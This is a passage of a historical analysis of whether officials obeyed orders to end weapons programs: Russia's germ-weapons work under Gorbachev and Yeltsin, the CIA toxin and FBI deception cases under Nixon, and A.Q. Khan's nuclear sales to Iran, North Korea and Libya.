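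Hoffman also suggests that Gorbachev was trapped by his own image. He had built his reputation on openness, and his government had repeatedly declared that it held no germ weapons and did only defensive research. Each declaration made the truth more damaging to admit. Yazov had used this argument against the Foreign Ministry in January 1990, and it applied even more strongly to Gorbachev after he gave his own answers to Thatcher and Bush.

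Two of the proposed explanations are that the generals wanted a strategic reserve and that Gorbachev himself wanted weapons he could hold in reserve to counter the American missile defence program. The first would explain the idle factories well. The second is weaker. Leitenberg found that the Soviet systems, bombs and sprays carried by medium-range aircraft, could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. They would have been a poor answer to missile defence. Alibek's account of germ warheads on the SS-18 would make the idea more credible, but it is the least supported part of his story.

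Gorbachev may also have thought the program a small matter. Hoffman notes that he put nuclear arms first, and Kalinin's price list shows how cheap the advocates of biological weapons could make their program look. In 1986 he could agree to remove the stocks, which inspectors might find, and leave the laboratories to people who said the work was needed for defence. That would have seemed a reasonable compromise to a leader with larger disputes to win. By 1990 he would have had to confess to that compromise, at a time when a confession would have done him the most harm. This account fits both the Politburo's plan and his evasions without assuming that he had a single motive for six years. It does assume that he understood in 1986 what he was leaving in place, which the documents do not prove.

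### Papers that are still closed

The Katayev collection is open to researchers, but it is an exception. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that all contemporary documents on the offensive program remained classified, and that none of the officers and officials who ran it had spoken or written about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Most of what outsiders know about the laboratories comes from former Biopreparat scientists. The Fifteenth Directorate's records are closed, and foreign inspectors have never been able to examine its three main institutes. Some papers no longer exist. According to the KGB, the Council of Ministers decided on 4 December 1990 to destroy the records of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, including the autopsy results. Gorbachev was then president, and four months earlier his foreign minister had assured Baker that the Soviet Union took American concerns most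 seriously.

Even the open papers are easy to miss, because Porfirenko files them under chemical weapons. He describes a report to Gorbachev dated 15 May 1990, almost certainly Zaikov's letter, as a report on chemical weapons, so a researcher who searched the register for biological weapons would not find it.

Three sets of documents would do most to settle the dispute. The five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 would show whether Gorbachev signed it, as Alibek remembers. The minutes of the Politburo's discussions in November 1986, with a list of those present, would show whether Gorbachev took part in the decision to keep the research. The requests for more time to destroy the stocks, with the replies, would show who granted them.

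## Whether an order to stop is obeyed: cases from Russia and the United States

Organizations do not always end a banned program when their leaders clearly order them to. Boris Yeltsin banned offensive germ-weapons work in Russia in April 1992, and Richard Nixon had given a similar order in the United States in November 1969. In both countries some officials carried on despite the order, for periods ranging from under two years to possibly more than thirty. The years under Yeltsin's predecessor, Mikhail Gorbachev, cannot show whether such an order would have been obeyed, because no known document shows that he forbade the whole program.

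### Yeltsin's decree of April 1992

Yeltsin had better information when he took over than Gorbachev had in 1985. At the end of 1991 the US government gave his foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, a CIA memorandum on the program, and one of Yeltsin's deputies wrote him a good report on it. Yeltsin told American and British officials privately that the Soviet government had lied to them. According to Leitenberg, he publicly acknowledged the program only because the United States forced him to.

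In January 1992 General Valentin Yevstigneev of the Fifteenth Directorate and Yuri Kalinin of Biopreparat advised Yeltsin to keep the biological weapons program going. He rejected the advice but left both men in their posts. On 28 February he set up a commission on the chemical and biological weapons treaties and appointed General Anatoly Kuntsevich to head it. Kuntsevich came from the chemical weapons establishment and had been resisting the destruction of chemical weapons since 1989. Ten years after Gorbachev's March 1991 order to destroy the chemical stocks, Russia had destroyed none of them, partly because of this resistance and partly because parliament had voted no money for the work.

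On 11 April 1992 Yeltsin signed the decree that banned offensive biological work and committed Russia to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Within months there was a sign that officials were not carrying it out. BWC members exchange annual reports on their biological activities, and in 1991 they agreed to include past weapons programs. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*, Russia's 1992 report left out Biopreparat, the Sverdlovsk outbreak and all weapons work involving genetic engineering, reportedly because generals who wanted to continue the program had tampered with the report. The omissions do not prove that work was continuing, since officers might also have wanted to hide past work.

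The second sign was testimony from two defectors. A scientist from Pasechnik's old institute reportedly told British officials that offensive work continued at some sites against Yeltsin's orders. Alibek, who had helped run Biopreparat from its headquarters, left for the United States that autumn and also said that parts of the program were still running. Defectors have reasons to make their news sound urgent, but these two had worked in different places and gave similar accounts to different governments. The United States and Britain concluded that the program was still active in September 1992, five months after the decree.

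Yeltsin promised the American and British leaders that he would soon dismiss Kalinin, Yevstigneev, Kuntsevich and General Stanislav Petrov, who had joined Kuntsevich in resisting chemical disarmament. None of them lost his post over the germ weapons program. Oleg Ignatiev, a lower-ranking official, had handled biological weapons at the VPK since the early 1980s. He did the same job on Yeltsin's commission and then in a new armaments directorate, so the same official handled the subject throughout the state's collapse and reorganization.

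### How the Trilateral talks wore out

The American and British governments pressed Russia to accept a formal arrangement, and in September 1992 the three governments issued the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the BWC and that some work, which it called experimental, had continued until March 1992. Leitenberg reports that Russia also committed to allowing access to the defence ministry's biological facilities. Visits to civilian sites between 1992 and 1994 confirmed the visitors' suspicions. The two sides never agreed on the separate terms needed for visits to military sites.

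Russian negotiators relied on two demands. The first was reciprocity, meaning that Russians could inspect the other parties' sites on the same terms. Soviet visitors had already toured American facilities under an earlier exchange, and afterwards accused the United States of continuing offensive work. Now Russian officials asked to see the medical research units that the US Army and Navy ran abroad. The second demand was for agreement on rules, procedures and a list of definitions before anyone visited a defence ministry site. The negotiators argued that earlier visitors had made false accusations because there were no such rules.

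Both demands had some justification, since inspectors need rules and a country that opens its laboratories can fairly ask to see those of other countries. But together they let the defence ministry keep foreigners out indefinitely without refusing a visit or openly disobeying the president. NTI gives further reasons why the talks failed, including the difficulty of keeping up political interest when other matters were more pressing.

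The Russian foreign ministry lost to the defence ministry, as it had in January 1990. By 1994 military and weapons officials were reversing concessions that the diplomats had made in negotiations. Secretary of State Warren Christopher and President Bill Clinton raised the issue, and a commission led by Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin discussed it, all without result. In 1996 Yeltsin made clear to Clinton that he did not want to hear about the matter again, and the process ended.

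### A president defied, or one who hardly tried

Yeltsin's officials may have defied him. He complained that they were stonewalling his deputies and that he could not find out what was happening. Until 1995, the American government's compliance reports treated him as a president who wanted to comply with the treaty but could not get his officials to do so. According to NTI, military leaders with an interest in the program shielded it more closely as foreign pressure grew, and many of them went on to control both Russia's biodefence work and the commission meant to oversee disarmament.

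Leitenberg takes a harsher view of Yeltsin, calling him inept, disinterested and "essentially oblivious", and thinks he assumed a decree would be enough. The American ambassador James Goodby, who dealt with Russia on arms control, compared Yeltsin to the Wizard of Oz and said he did not run his own government.

The best evidence for the harsher view of Yeltsin is that he appointed Kuntsevich before anyone had defied his decree, when he could have chosen the deputy who had sent him the honest report. In his defence, the program had been so secret that almost everyone who understood it had helped to run it, and a commission of outsiders might not have known which questions to ask. But that does not excuse his failure to dismiss the men who had advised him to continue the violation. By September 1992 he knew who they were, his own government had admitted the violation, and he had told two foreign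 leaders that these men would be dismissed.

Yeltsin later had stronger reasons to leave the generals alone. In October 1993 the army shelled the Russian parliament building on his behalf, and he could hardly purge officers soon afterwards over a program that most Russians had never heard of. Western governments also did not want to weaken him, as they had not wanted to weaken Gorbachev, so he faced few consequences for inaction. The evidence fits the view that officials defied Yeltsin in 1992 and that he had come to tolerate their defiance by 1996.

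The decree still had some effect. Biopreparat's institutes and the agriculture ministry's sites accepted Western money to convert to civilian work, and Leitenberg reports that the access that came with the money convinced visitors they had converted. Biopreparat's only customer for weapons work had been the defence ministry, and its scientists could earn a living from medicines with help getting started. The military institutes were funded by the defence ministry and had nothing to gain from letting foreigners in, so they stayed closed to them.

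### The closed military institutes since 1996

The three institutes are at Kirov, Sergiev Posad (formerly Zagorsk) and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk). NTI adds a fourth, the military medicine institute in St Petersburg. Senator Richard Lugar, who had co-written the American law that paid for dismantling Soviet weapons, once travelled to Kirov after hearing that he might be let in, but officials turned him away at the last minute. NTI, whose account runs to about 2014, reports that generals who had led the Soviet program were directing these sites.

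Vladimir Putin's government has withdrawn much of what Yeltsin conceded. According to Zilinskas, senior officials under Putin have said that the Soviet program was purely defensive and broke no law. In February 2012 Putin, then prime minister and about to return to the presidency, published an article that listed "genetic" weapons among those based on new physical principles. The next month his defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, confirmed that the ministry had a plan to develop such weapons. Leitenberg told a congressional committee in 2014 that nobody had revoked or clarified the remark. Zilinskas thinks the Putin government may build a third generation of germ weapons on what remains of the Soviet program.

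The single word "genetic" in a list that also included "wave" and "psychophysical" weapons is weak evidence of a program. But it matters for judging how far the leader was involved, because an institute that worked on genetic weapons after 2012 could point to the president's own article, which would make its work hard to describe as defiance.

American assessments have hardened over the same years. In its 2010 annual compliance report, the State Department noted Russian research with both civilian and military uses but found no indication that its purpose violated the treaty. In 2013 the department called the purpose unclear. By April 2021 it had concluded that Russia "maintains an offensive [biological weapons] program" and was violating Articles I and II of the BWC (NDU Press, 2023). The department repeated the finding in its 2023 report.

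The public cannot judge how much of this change reflects new evidence, because the U.S. State Department (2025) reserves some information for classified versions of its report. The 2025 edition records that Russia had also stopped supplying data on its conventional forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. Russia last supplied this data in December 2021. Secrecy about three laboratories is weaker evidence about what happens inside them when a government is also secretive about its conventional forces.

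The newest physical evidence concerns Sergiev Posad. The Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia* relays a Washington Post investigation that found ten new buildings there, with more than 250,000 square feet of space, in images taken after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Experts who studied the images noted large air-handling units on the roofs, underground structures and what may be a power plant, and one said these suggested laboratories of the highest containment level. According to The Geopost, video of a visit by Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, to the 48th Central Research Institute, the military body that runs the site, shows an airlock and a steel tank. Such laboratories use tanks of this kind to treat waste water, but a specialist could say only that this one might serve that purpose.

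The commander at Sergiev Posad, Sergey Borisevich, has called the site the "backbone of the country's biological defense system", according to NTI's *Risky Business*. A defensive program would need much the same buildings, since vaccine researchers must also handle live viruses safely, and in 2014 Russian officials announced that the military laboratories had developed experimental Ebola vaccines. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Russia would build such laboratories if it had an offensive program and a 70% chance if it had only a defensive one. Someone who thought the two equally likely before seeing the images would then put the chance of an offensive program at only 56%. The images show that the work is growing and that somebody senior is paying for it. Outsiders would have to see the records or talk freely to the staff to learn its purpose.

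A recent death at a civilian institute again showed how little Russia discloses. In October 2026 foreign governments were asking how an employee of the anti-plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, had died. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that Russian officials denied a laboratory accident, while the World Health Organization wanted to know what had caused her pneumonia and why the authorities had at first monitored nearly 200 of her contacts. The United States warned Moscow that its silence ran counter to its international health obligations, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). The anti-plague institutes exist to control natural outbreaks, though all of them took part in Soviet biodefence and some reportedly supplied material to the weapons program. Nothing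 known about the death points to weapons work.

### Nixon's orders and the CIA's shellfish toxin

Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and extended the order in February 1970 to toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce. The Army obeyed. Leitenberg reports that it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and that the government converted the facilities. A large program with its own laboratories, staff and production plant ended within three years because a president ordered it. Of these cases, this is the best evidence for the view that leaders decide. It helped that Nixon had announced the decision publicly and that the weapons belonged to a service that could count them.

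For years, a small Army unit at Fort Detrick in Maryland had made and stored poisons for the CIA. After Nixon's order on toxins, a CIA scientist took about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, roughly two teaspoons, from the unit's staff and put it in a little-used agency laboratory, where it stayed for five years. A fraction of a milligram can kill if injected, so this was enough to kill many thousands of people.

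CIA officers found the toxin in 1975 during a review of the agency's past. William Colby, then the director, reported the find, and the Church Committee made it the subject of its first public hearings that September. Nathan Gordon, who had headed the agency's chemistry branch, testified that he and his staff had decided to keep the toxin. He had understood the president's order to apply to the Defense Department, and he regarded the toxin as a chemical. It was also expensive and very hard to make. Richard Helms, the director in 1970, testified that he had told his staff to get rid of such material. He gave the instruction only orally, and Gordon said he never received it.

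Gordon's first reason could have been an honest mistake about whom the order covered. His second is weaker, because Nixon had issued the toxin order to settle whether toxins counted as biological weapons. By this testimony, Gordon defied Nixon and perhaps Helms, although nobody can check Helms's order because it was not written down. Both men also had reason to remember events as they did, since Helms could be blamed for not giving the order and Gordon for ignoring it. A signed order from Helms would have left Gordon no room to misread the president and shown the senators whom to blame.

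The toxin probably did not put the United States in breach of the BWC, though it came close. No treaty yet bound the country in 1970. The convention covers toxins as well as germs, but members had nine months after it entered into force in March 1975 to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes. The CIA found the toxin well within that period. If nobody had found it by the end of December, the United States would have been holding a banned poison while its diplomats stated in good faith that it had none. International law would still have attributed Gordon's decision to the state.

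### The false messages to Moscow

In the mid-1960s, the FBI and the Army began feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. One of their channels was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer whom the Americans had recruited. They aimed to mislead Soviet scientists about which chemical and biological agents the United States had chosen. After Nixon's announcement, they added the false claim that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive program.

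Nixon's order dealt with weapons and did not mention double agents, so the people running the operation could say they had not disobeyed it. But they were telling Moscow that the president's promise was a lie while his diplomats were negotiating a treaty that depended on it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, chaired a committee to oversee covert operations, but it did not cover everything the FBI did. The National Security Council learned of the messages in early 1971 only because the FBI described the operation to a group of officials at the State Department, and one of them saw what it meant and passed the word on. The messages stopped within months.

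It is not clear how the operation ended. The FBI and the Army may have sent a last message, or they may have just stopped sending them. If they just stopped, anyone in Moscow who had believed the story had no reason to stop believing it. The American government then seems to have forgotten the operation until Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, made a remark about it. His remark prompted the CIA to study what Soviet officials had believed after 1969.

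Leitenberg concluded that the messages did not influence Soviet policy because the later Central Committee papers do not mention them and none of the former officials and scientists he interviewed had heard of them. The available accounts of the scientists' 1971 memorandum to the Central Committee, and of the decision that followed, do not mention them either. These accounts are more useful than the later papers because they concern the decision itself, but they are second-hand, and the original documents remain secret. Soviet intelligence also never identified where in the United States the supposed program was. The messages may have done no harm, but their senders could not have known that.

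### Discovery and what came after it

| Case | What continued after the order | Who found out | Time until discovery | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1992 | Offensive work at some sites, with the military institutes closed to outsiders | American and British officials, through defectors | About five months | No confirmed end after 34 years |
| CIA toxin, 1970 | About 11 grams of poison in one laboratory | CIA staff | Five years | The agency gave it up |
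| FBI and Army messages, 1969 | False reports through double agents | A State Department official at a briefing | Just over a year | Ended within months |

The Russian violation was by far the largest of the three, and outsiders discovered it soonest, yet it is the only one that nobody has been able to show has ended. In the American cases, the people who learned of the disobedience could report it to someone who wanted it stopped and had power over the organization. Foreign governments could take their evidence about Russia only to Yeltsin, who did nothing with it.

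Full obedience is also less likely in a larger program. Suppose a program has 45 sites and each has a 90% chance of obeying an order to close. On average four or five sites would carry on, and the chance that all 45 would stop is under 1%. This assumes that each site decides for itself. The Russian military institutes answered to one ministry, so they were more likely to obey or disobey together, and Yeltsin had to persuade only that ministry to close them all. Gordon's laboratory, by contrast, misread or ignored the order on its own while the rest of the program shut down.

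The two American cases may make the American system look better than it was. Historians know about them because someone came across them, and a jar of toxin that nobody found would have left no record.

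## Whether A.Q. Khan acted for Pakistan or for himself

Historians can compare what officials did with what their leader had ordered in the Russian and American cases, but this is harder for A.Q. Khan, whose network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya between about 1987 and 2003. No published document shows a Pakistani leader approving the sales. The nearest thing to a ban is a policy against nuclear exports that Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto adopted in December 1988, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box*. Most of the other evidence comes from inspectors, from people who may themselves be to blame, and from Khan, whose public and private accounts conflict.

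### How Khan gained his autonomy

After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main supplier countries tightened their export rules, and Pakistan could not openly buy an enrichment plant. Clary (2004) reports in *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* that Khan left a European enrichment consortium with stolen centrifuge designs and a list of 100 companies that supplied it. He then got around the rules by buying what Pakistan needed through middlemen, importers and front companies. A government that wants such a network has to let it hide its payments and disguise its cargoes. Pakistani officials later said that Khan had broad autonomy and almost no oversight because they had designed the program to be covert and to deliver results.

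The same network could send goods out as well as bring them in. Clary thinks that in the late 1980s Khan began to order more parts than Pakistan needed. KRL also had old machines to spare, because it was moving from its first centrifuge, the aluminium-rotor P-1, to designs in a stronger steel. Khan could already order planes to collect parts and get containers through customs. An official who saw a crate of centrifuge parts at an airport could not easily tell whether it was arriving or leaving.

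Four Pakistani agencies screened people who joined the nuclear establishment, but top officials were screened only by their own organizations, so Khan vouched for himself and his closest deputies. The army officers in charge of security at KRL were close to retirement, and Clary suggests that they gave him a free hand because they hoped for jobs afterwards. *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (Cronin, Kronstadt and Squassoni, 2005), a report for the US Congress, quotes an aide to President Pervez Musharraf who said that Khan had "a completely blank check". It also cites reports that KRL was off-limits to Inter-Services Intelligence, the main spy agency. If those reports are right, they weaken Mishra's argument that the exports needed official approval.

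KRL worked on uranium and liquid-fuel missiles, and its rival, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, worked on plutonium and solid-fuel missiles. In *South Asia's Distinctive Arms Race*, a review of a history of the program in Arms Control Today, Michael Krepon retells an episode from May 1998, three days after India tested nuclear weapons. A KRL official asked the Commission for two bombs to test and spoke with such authority that its staff thought the government had chosen KRL to conduct the tests. The army chief, Jehangir Karamat, gave the task to the Commission. If KRL's staff could bluff fellow weapons scientists, they could probably bluff a pilot or a customs officer.

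Khan's fame also protected him. He received Pakistan's highest civilian honour in 1996 and again in 1999, and his reputation as the father of the bomb made him awkward to investigate. Clary mentions that Khan bought a hotel in West Africa and named it after his wife, and that Pakistan's regulators apparently missed even this.

Khan's superiors also changed over time. General Zia ul-Haq ruled until his death in 1988. From then until Musharraf's coup in 1999, the prime minister, the president and the army chief shared power, and several of them have since blamed each other. General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, said that Bhutto and President Ghulam Ishaq Khan had control over A.Q. Khan. Bhutto said that senior officials or officers were covering up their own part. Farooq Leghari, president from 1993 to 1997, insisted that presidents and prime ministers knew everything about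 the weapons program, but said he had heard nothing of any exports. Any of the three office-holders might count as the leader in these years, and one could approve a sale that another had forbidden.

### What the network sold

| Customer | Years | What it received | What it gave in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | About 1987 to the mid-1990s | P-1 drawings, centrifuge parts and P-2 drawings | Reportedly millions of dollars, paid into private accounts |
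| North Korea | From the mid-1990s or 1997, possibly until 2003 | Old P-1 centrifuges, parts, drawings and uranium gas | Disputed, possibly missile technology |
| Libya | From the 1990s to 2003 | Complete centrifuges, parts and a nuclear weapon design | Estimates run from $50 million to over $100 million |

Whether Khan acted for Pakistan or for himself needs a separate answer for each of his three customers, because the Pakistani army had a possible motive for helping Iran, an existing partnership with North Korea and almost nothing to gain from Libya.

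### Iran

Iran told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary in about 1987, when Zia was in charge of Pakistan. Cronin and colleagues add that Pakistan and Iran reportedly signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1986, with unknown terms, and that Iranian scientists trained in Pakistan in 1988. Pakistani officials therefore probably approved some nuclear contact with Iran. The centrifuge sales could have been a secret part of this contact, or Khan could have met his customers through it and made his own arrangements.

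Most of the accusations concern General Beg, who admired the Iranian revolution and hoped that an alliance of Muslim states could stand up to the United States. An American assistant secretary of defence recalled that in January 1990 Beg warned him that Pakistan might have to share nuclear technology with Iran if American support fell short. An aide to Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif said that Beg proposed selling the technology to Iran in 1991. The American ambassador, Robert Oakley, said that in the same year Beg described an understanding with the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, under which Pakistan would help with Iran's nuclear program in return for oil and conventional weapons. Beg denies these accounts.

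Sharif's aide had a political reason to accuse a general, but the two Americans had no obvious reason to shield Khan. Yet the first two accounts describe a threat and a proposal made when the sales had already been going on for several years. Beg may not have known about the sales, or he may have wanted political cover for them. Only Oakley's account describes a settled arrangement. Clary objects that the sales began before Beg became army chief and seem to have continued after he left, so Beg's role can't explain all of them. Beg could still have encouraged the sales made during his tenure, and Krepon doubts that every transfer to Iran in that period lacked official sanction.

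Bhutto said that officers and scientists asked her several times between 1988 and 1990 for permission to export nuclear technology, and that she refused. If she is right, anyone who helped Iran in those years defied her. But her defence adviser, General Imtiaz Ali, reportedly pressed Khan to send Iran outdated P-1 centrifuges. Ali died before this accusation became public.

The known rewards went to individuals. Iran allegedly paid millions of dollars into foreign accounts held by Khan and his colleague Mohammed Farooq, and it may have given Khan a villa on the Caspian Sea, though he denied ever visiting the country. No oil or weapons deal of the kind Oakley described is known to have followed. Iran also complained that its centrifuges kept crashing because the parts were poor. This fits a laboratory head clearing out old stock better than a general arming an ally, who would have had reason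 to send better parts.

The evidence is too thin to judge how involved Zia was in 1987 and 1988. From 1988 to 1991, Beg, the army chief, may have approved the sales in outline while the prime minister forbade them. No public evidence shows that any leader knew more than rumours in the years after Beg retired.

### North Korea

Pakistan's missile trade with North Korea was state policy. It began by about 1992, and KRL built missiles with North Korean help. Bhutto visited Pyongyang in 1993, General Karamat reportedly went in secret in December 1997, and Khan went about a dozen times. None of these visits proves a nuclear deal, since the missile trade would explain them all. That trade would also have hidden a nuclear deal well, because centrifuges could travel on planes already cleared to fly.

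Khan reportedly signed a statement accepting responsibility for sending North Korea discarded centrifuges, drawings, technical data and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Pakistan's government kept denying any nuclear transfer, although its officials had told reporters in background briefings that the sales began in 1997.

Pakistan's foreign currency reserves fell dangerously low in 1996. Those who believe the state was involved argue that Pakistan could no longer pay for North Korea's Nodong missile and offered enrichment technology instead. Musharraf replied that Pakistan paid money for whatever it bought from North Korea. Clary doubts the barter because Pakistan had better, solid-fuel missiles from China by 1997 and, with a defence budget of nearly $3 billion, could surely have found another way to pay.

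Clary's point about the Chinese missiles is a good one if Pakistan acted as a single buyer. But the Atomic Energy Commission was working on solid-fuel missiles, and KRL needed North Korea's liquid-fuel design to compete with it. A swap could therefore have made sense for KRL even if it made little sense for Pakistan, and KRL would have lost little by giving up discarded centrifuges. No published evidence settles whether such a swap took place.

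Khan told investigators that Musharraf and two earlier army chiefs had known about and approved his help to North Korea, according to a Washington Post report that Cronin and colleagues cite. Other accounts name the two as Karamat and Abdul Waheed. A friend of Khan's said that Karamat, who was responsible for the missile program in the late 1990s, had been "aware of everything". Khan and his friend both had reason to spread the blame. A raid by Inter-Services Intelligence on a plane that Khan had chartered to North Korea, part of an investigation that began in 2000, is evidence against their account. The agents found nothing, perhaps because someone had warned Khan. If the agency had known that its leaders had approved the cargo, it would have had no reason to search for it, unless the raid was staged for the Americans.

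Of Khan's three customers, North Korea is the one whose nuclear purchases Pakistan's army leaders are most likely to have known about, and David Albright reached a similar judgment. The army leaders certainly approved the missile trade with North Korea. They probably tolerated the nuclear transfers that accompanied it, and if Pakistan bartered nuclear technology for missiles, at least one of them approved that too.

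### Libya

Libya bought the most. IAEA inspectors found that in 1997 it had received 20 complete P-1 centrifuges and parts for another 200. In 2000 it received two P-2 machines and ordered 10,000 more. In 2001 or 2002 it obtained instructions, partly in Chinese, for building a 1960s-type nuclear weapon. They arrived in a bag from an Islamabad dry cleaner. Experts suspect that China had given the design to Pakistan.

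A strategic motive for the sale to Libya is hard to find. Libya had helped to pay for Pakistan's own bomb in its early years, contributing an estimated $100 million to $500 million, but that debt was two decades old and Libya was now paying again. Clary notes that Saudi Arabia reportedly paid $3 billion for 36 to 40 Chinese missiles, so $50 million to $100 million for a nearly complete weapons program was a poor price for a state to accept. Even $100 million, spread over the six years from 1997 to 2003, comes to about $17 million a year, which was less than 0.6% of Pakistan's defence budget but a fortune for Khan and a few partners.

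The deliveries also continued after Musharraf removed Khan from his laboratory, KRL, in March 2001. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted centrifuge equipment bound for Libya in the Mediterranean aboard the ship BBC China. By then much of the business ran through Dubai and Malaysia, where orders to KRL did not apply. Malaysia later jailed Khan's associate Buhary Syed Abu Tahir.

No witness has credibly accused a Pakistani leader of approving the sales to Libya. "Deceived" is the most likely grade, though the leaders had made deceiving them easy by letting Khan vouch for himself. The weapon design is the hardest item to explain as private trade, because it was among the state's most sensitive secrets and somebody had to copy it. But Khan had run a weapons laboratory for 25 years and may have had access to a copy.

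Khan's customers exposed him before Pakistan's government did. Iran admitted in October 2003 that it had used foreign suppliers, after the IAEA pressed it to explain traces of highly enriched uranium. Khan had reportedly written to his Iranian clients to urge them to destroy some facilities and say that their Pakistani contacts were dead. In December Libya gave up its weapons programs and described its purchases to American officials and others.

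### The rogue case

Clary (2005), in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, argues that Khan was "largely a rogue actor". The strongest reason for thinking so, given in Clary's earlier article, is that Pakistan would have run large risks for very small gains if its leaders had knowingly taken part in the network.

The sales to Iran best illustrate his argument from risk. In the 1980s the United States gave Pakistan about $600 million a year in military and economic aid. If there was even a 1% chance that the sales would come out and cost Pakistan a year's aid, its expected loss was $6 million, which may have been as much as Iran paid. Khan would have kept his share of the payment, while the state would have borne any loss of aid. The United States cut off the aid in 1990 because it could no longer certify that Pakistan had no bomb. For most of the following decade Pakistani leaders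 had less American goodwill to lose, so the argument is weaker for the start of the North Korean and Libyan sales.

Events after the exposure also weaken the argument a little. The United States imposed no sanctions on Pakistan over Khan. In March 2004, six weeks after his confession, it announced that Pakistan would become a "major non-NATO ally", a status that makes military cooperation easier. A leader who expected such leniency might have thought the sales fairly safe. But the leniency owed much to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which nobody in Pakistan's government could have foreseen in 1987 or 1997.

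The other main argument that A.Q. Khan acted for himself is in *Eating Grass* (2012), the book Krepon was reviewing, by the retired brigadier Feroz Khan (no relation). Feroz Khan accepts that the state ran the purchasing network, but says that a second, profit-making network grew up beside it without official approval and that its reach shocked the authorities when they discovered it. He had interviewed many of the officers and scientists involved, though not A.Q. Khan. He had also worked in the Strategic Plans Division, the military staff that took over supervision of the laboratories, so his own colleagues claimed to have fixed the failure he described. Krepon calls the book semiofficial. Feroz Khan was also one of the two advisers on Clary's thesis, so the two accounts probably share sources, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

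Neither account shows that KRL as an organization sought the sales. Farooq and other staff took part, and tens of thousands of dollars reportedly turned up in the bank accounts of KRL scientists. But some Pakistani commentators pointed out that there was no evidence the exports were ever laboratory policy, and the money seems to have gone to individuals, not into KRL's budget. The North Korean missile work may be an exception, because KRL needed it to compete with the Commission. Khan's other dealings look more like a few employees selling their agency's property than an agency protecting its mission.

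### The complicity case

Khan's own statements are the most quoted evidence for state involvement, but also the least reliable. In his televised confession, he said that no government official had ever authorized his activities. He had reportedly named army chiefs to investigators in private, and his daughter had reportedly taken abroad documents and a recorded statement showing that Musharraf and other senior officers knew about his activities. He later retracted the public confession. Both versions were useful to him, since the public one came a day before his pardon and the private one gave the generals a reason to treat him gently.

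Military cargo planes sometimes carried Khan's goods, and soldiers guarded the places they came from. Cronin and colleagues conclude that Khan could not have functioned without some cooperation from military personnel. The Pakistani government in effect agreed when it charged three retired officers and four civilian scientists on 11 February 2004. The accused included brigadiers who had been in charge of security at Khan Research Laboratories (KRL). It is unclear how high the cooperation went. Clary argues that Khan had earned the power to order planes by delivering the bomb, and that a security officer hoping for a job at KRL did not need a general's order to ignore the shipments.

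Musharraf's leniency is also suspicious. He pardoned Khan on 5 February 2004, and although the government soon called the pardon conditional, Khan kept his money. Two former prime ministers, by contrast, were in exile and barred from office over much less serious corruption charges. But the leniency also has an innocent political explanation. When parliament met later that month, opposition parties accused Musharraf both of covering up for the army and of humiliating a national hero to please the Americans. A trial would have humiliated Khan further and let him publicly accuse Musharraf of covering up for the army.

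The neglected warnings are harder to explain away. Several KRL scientists reportedly told government officials before the 1998 tests that Khan was acting suspiciously, and American officials raised suspicions in 2000. Musharraf said in February 2004 that he had long suspected Khan but that Washington had not given him convincing evidence until the autumn of 2003. This defense is partly fair, since Clary agrees that Western governments never gave Pakistan intelligence it could act on, and Pakistani officials were used to Western attempts to obstruct their program. But Musharraf did not need American evidence to audit KRL. He also said he had retired Khan in 2001 to stop him passing on more secrets, yet he then made Khan an adviser with cabinet rank and let him travel abroad for nearly three years.

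Pakistan refused to let American or IAEA investigators question Khan. The refusal is consistent with Khan having acted either for the state or for himself, but it meant foreign governments had to rely on Musharraf for anything Khan said.

### What the Bush–Putin records add

Records of President George W. Bush's conversations with Vladimir Putin show that Washington was getting little from this arrangement. The National Security Archive (2025) sued for the records after the Bush presidential library estimated that its review might take 12 years, and published the first three on 23 December 2025.

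The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2005) covers half an hour of talks between Bush and Putin in the Oval Office on 16 September 2005. When they discussed Iran's laboratories, Putin said that cooperation with Pakistan still existed. Bush said he had told Musharraf he was worried about transfers to Iran and North Korea. He added that Khan and some associates were under house arrest, and that he kept reminding Musharraf he wanted to know what they had said. "Either he's getting nothing or he's not being forthcoming," Bush said. Putin then said that inspectors had found uranium of Pakistani origin in Iran's centrifuges, and Bush agreed.

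Bush's remark departed from his administration's more relaxed public position. In March 2004 American officials said they had not asked for access to Khan and did not think it necessary. After a later White House meeting, officials told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in *No tension over access to AQ Khan*, that Bush had urged Musharraf to get more information from Khan but had not asked to question him directly. By September 2005, 19 months after the confession, Bush still did not know what Khan had told his interrogators and suspected that Musharraf might be withholding it. Musharraf could have been hiding his own part, or Khan could have refused to talk.

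The memorandum does not identify who authorized the sales. Putin gave no evidence for his claim that cooperation was continuing, and Bush neither accepted nor rejected it. The uranium contamination had been public since 2004, when IAEA inspectors suspected that the contaminated parts had come from Pakistan. The uranium connects the parts to a Pakistani plant but cannot show whether a general authorized the shipment or someone stole the parts.

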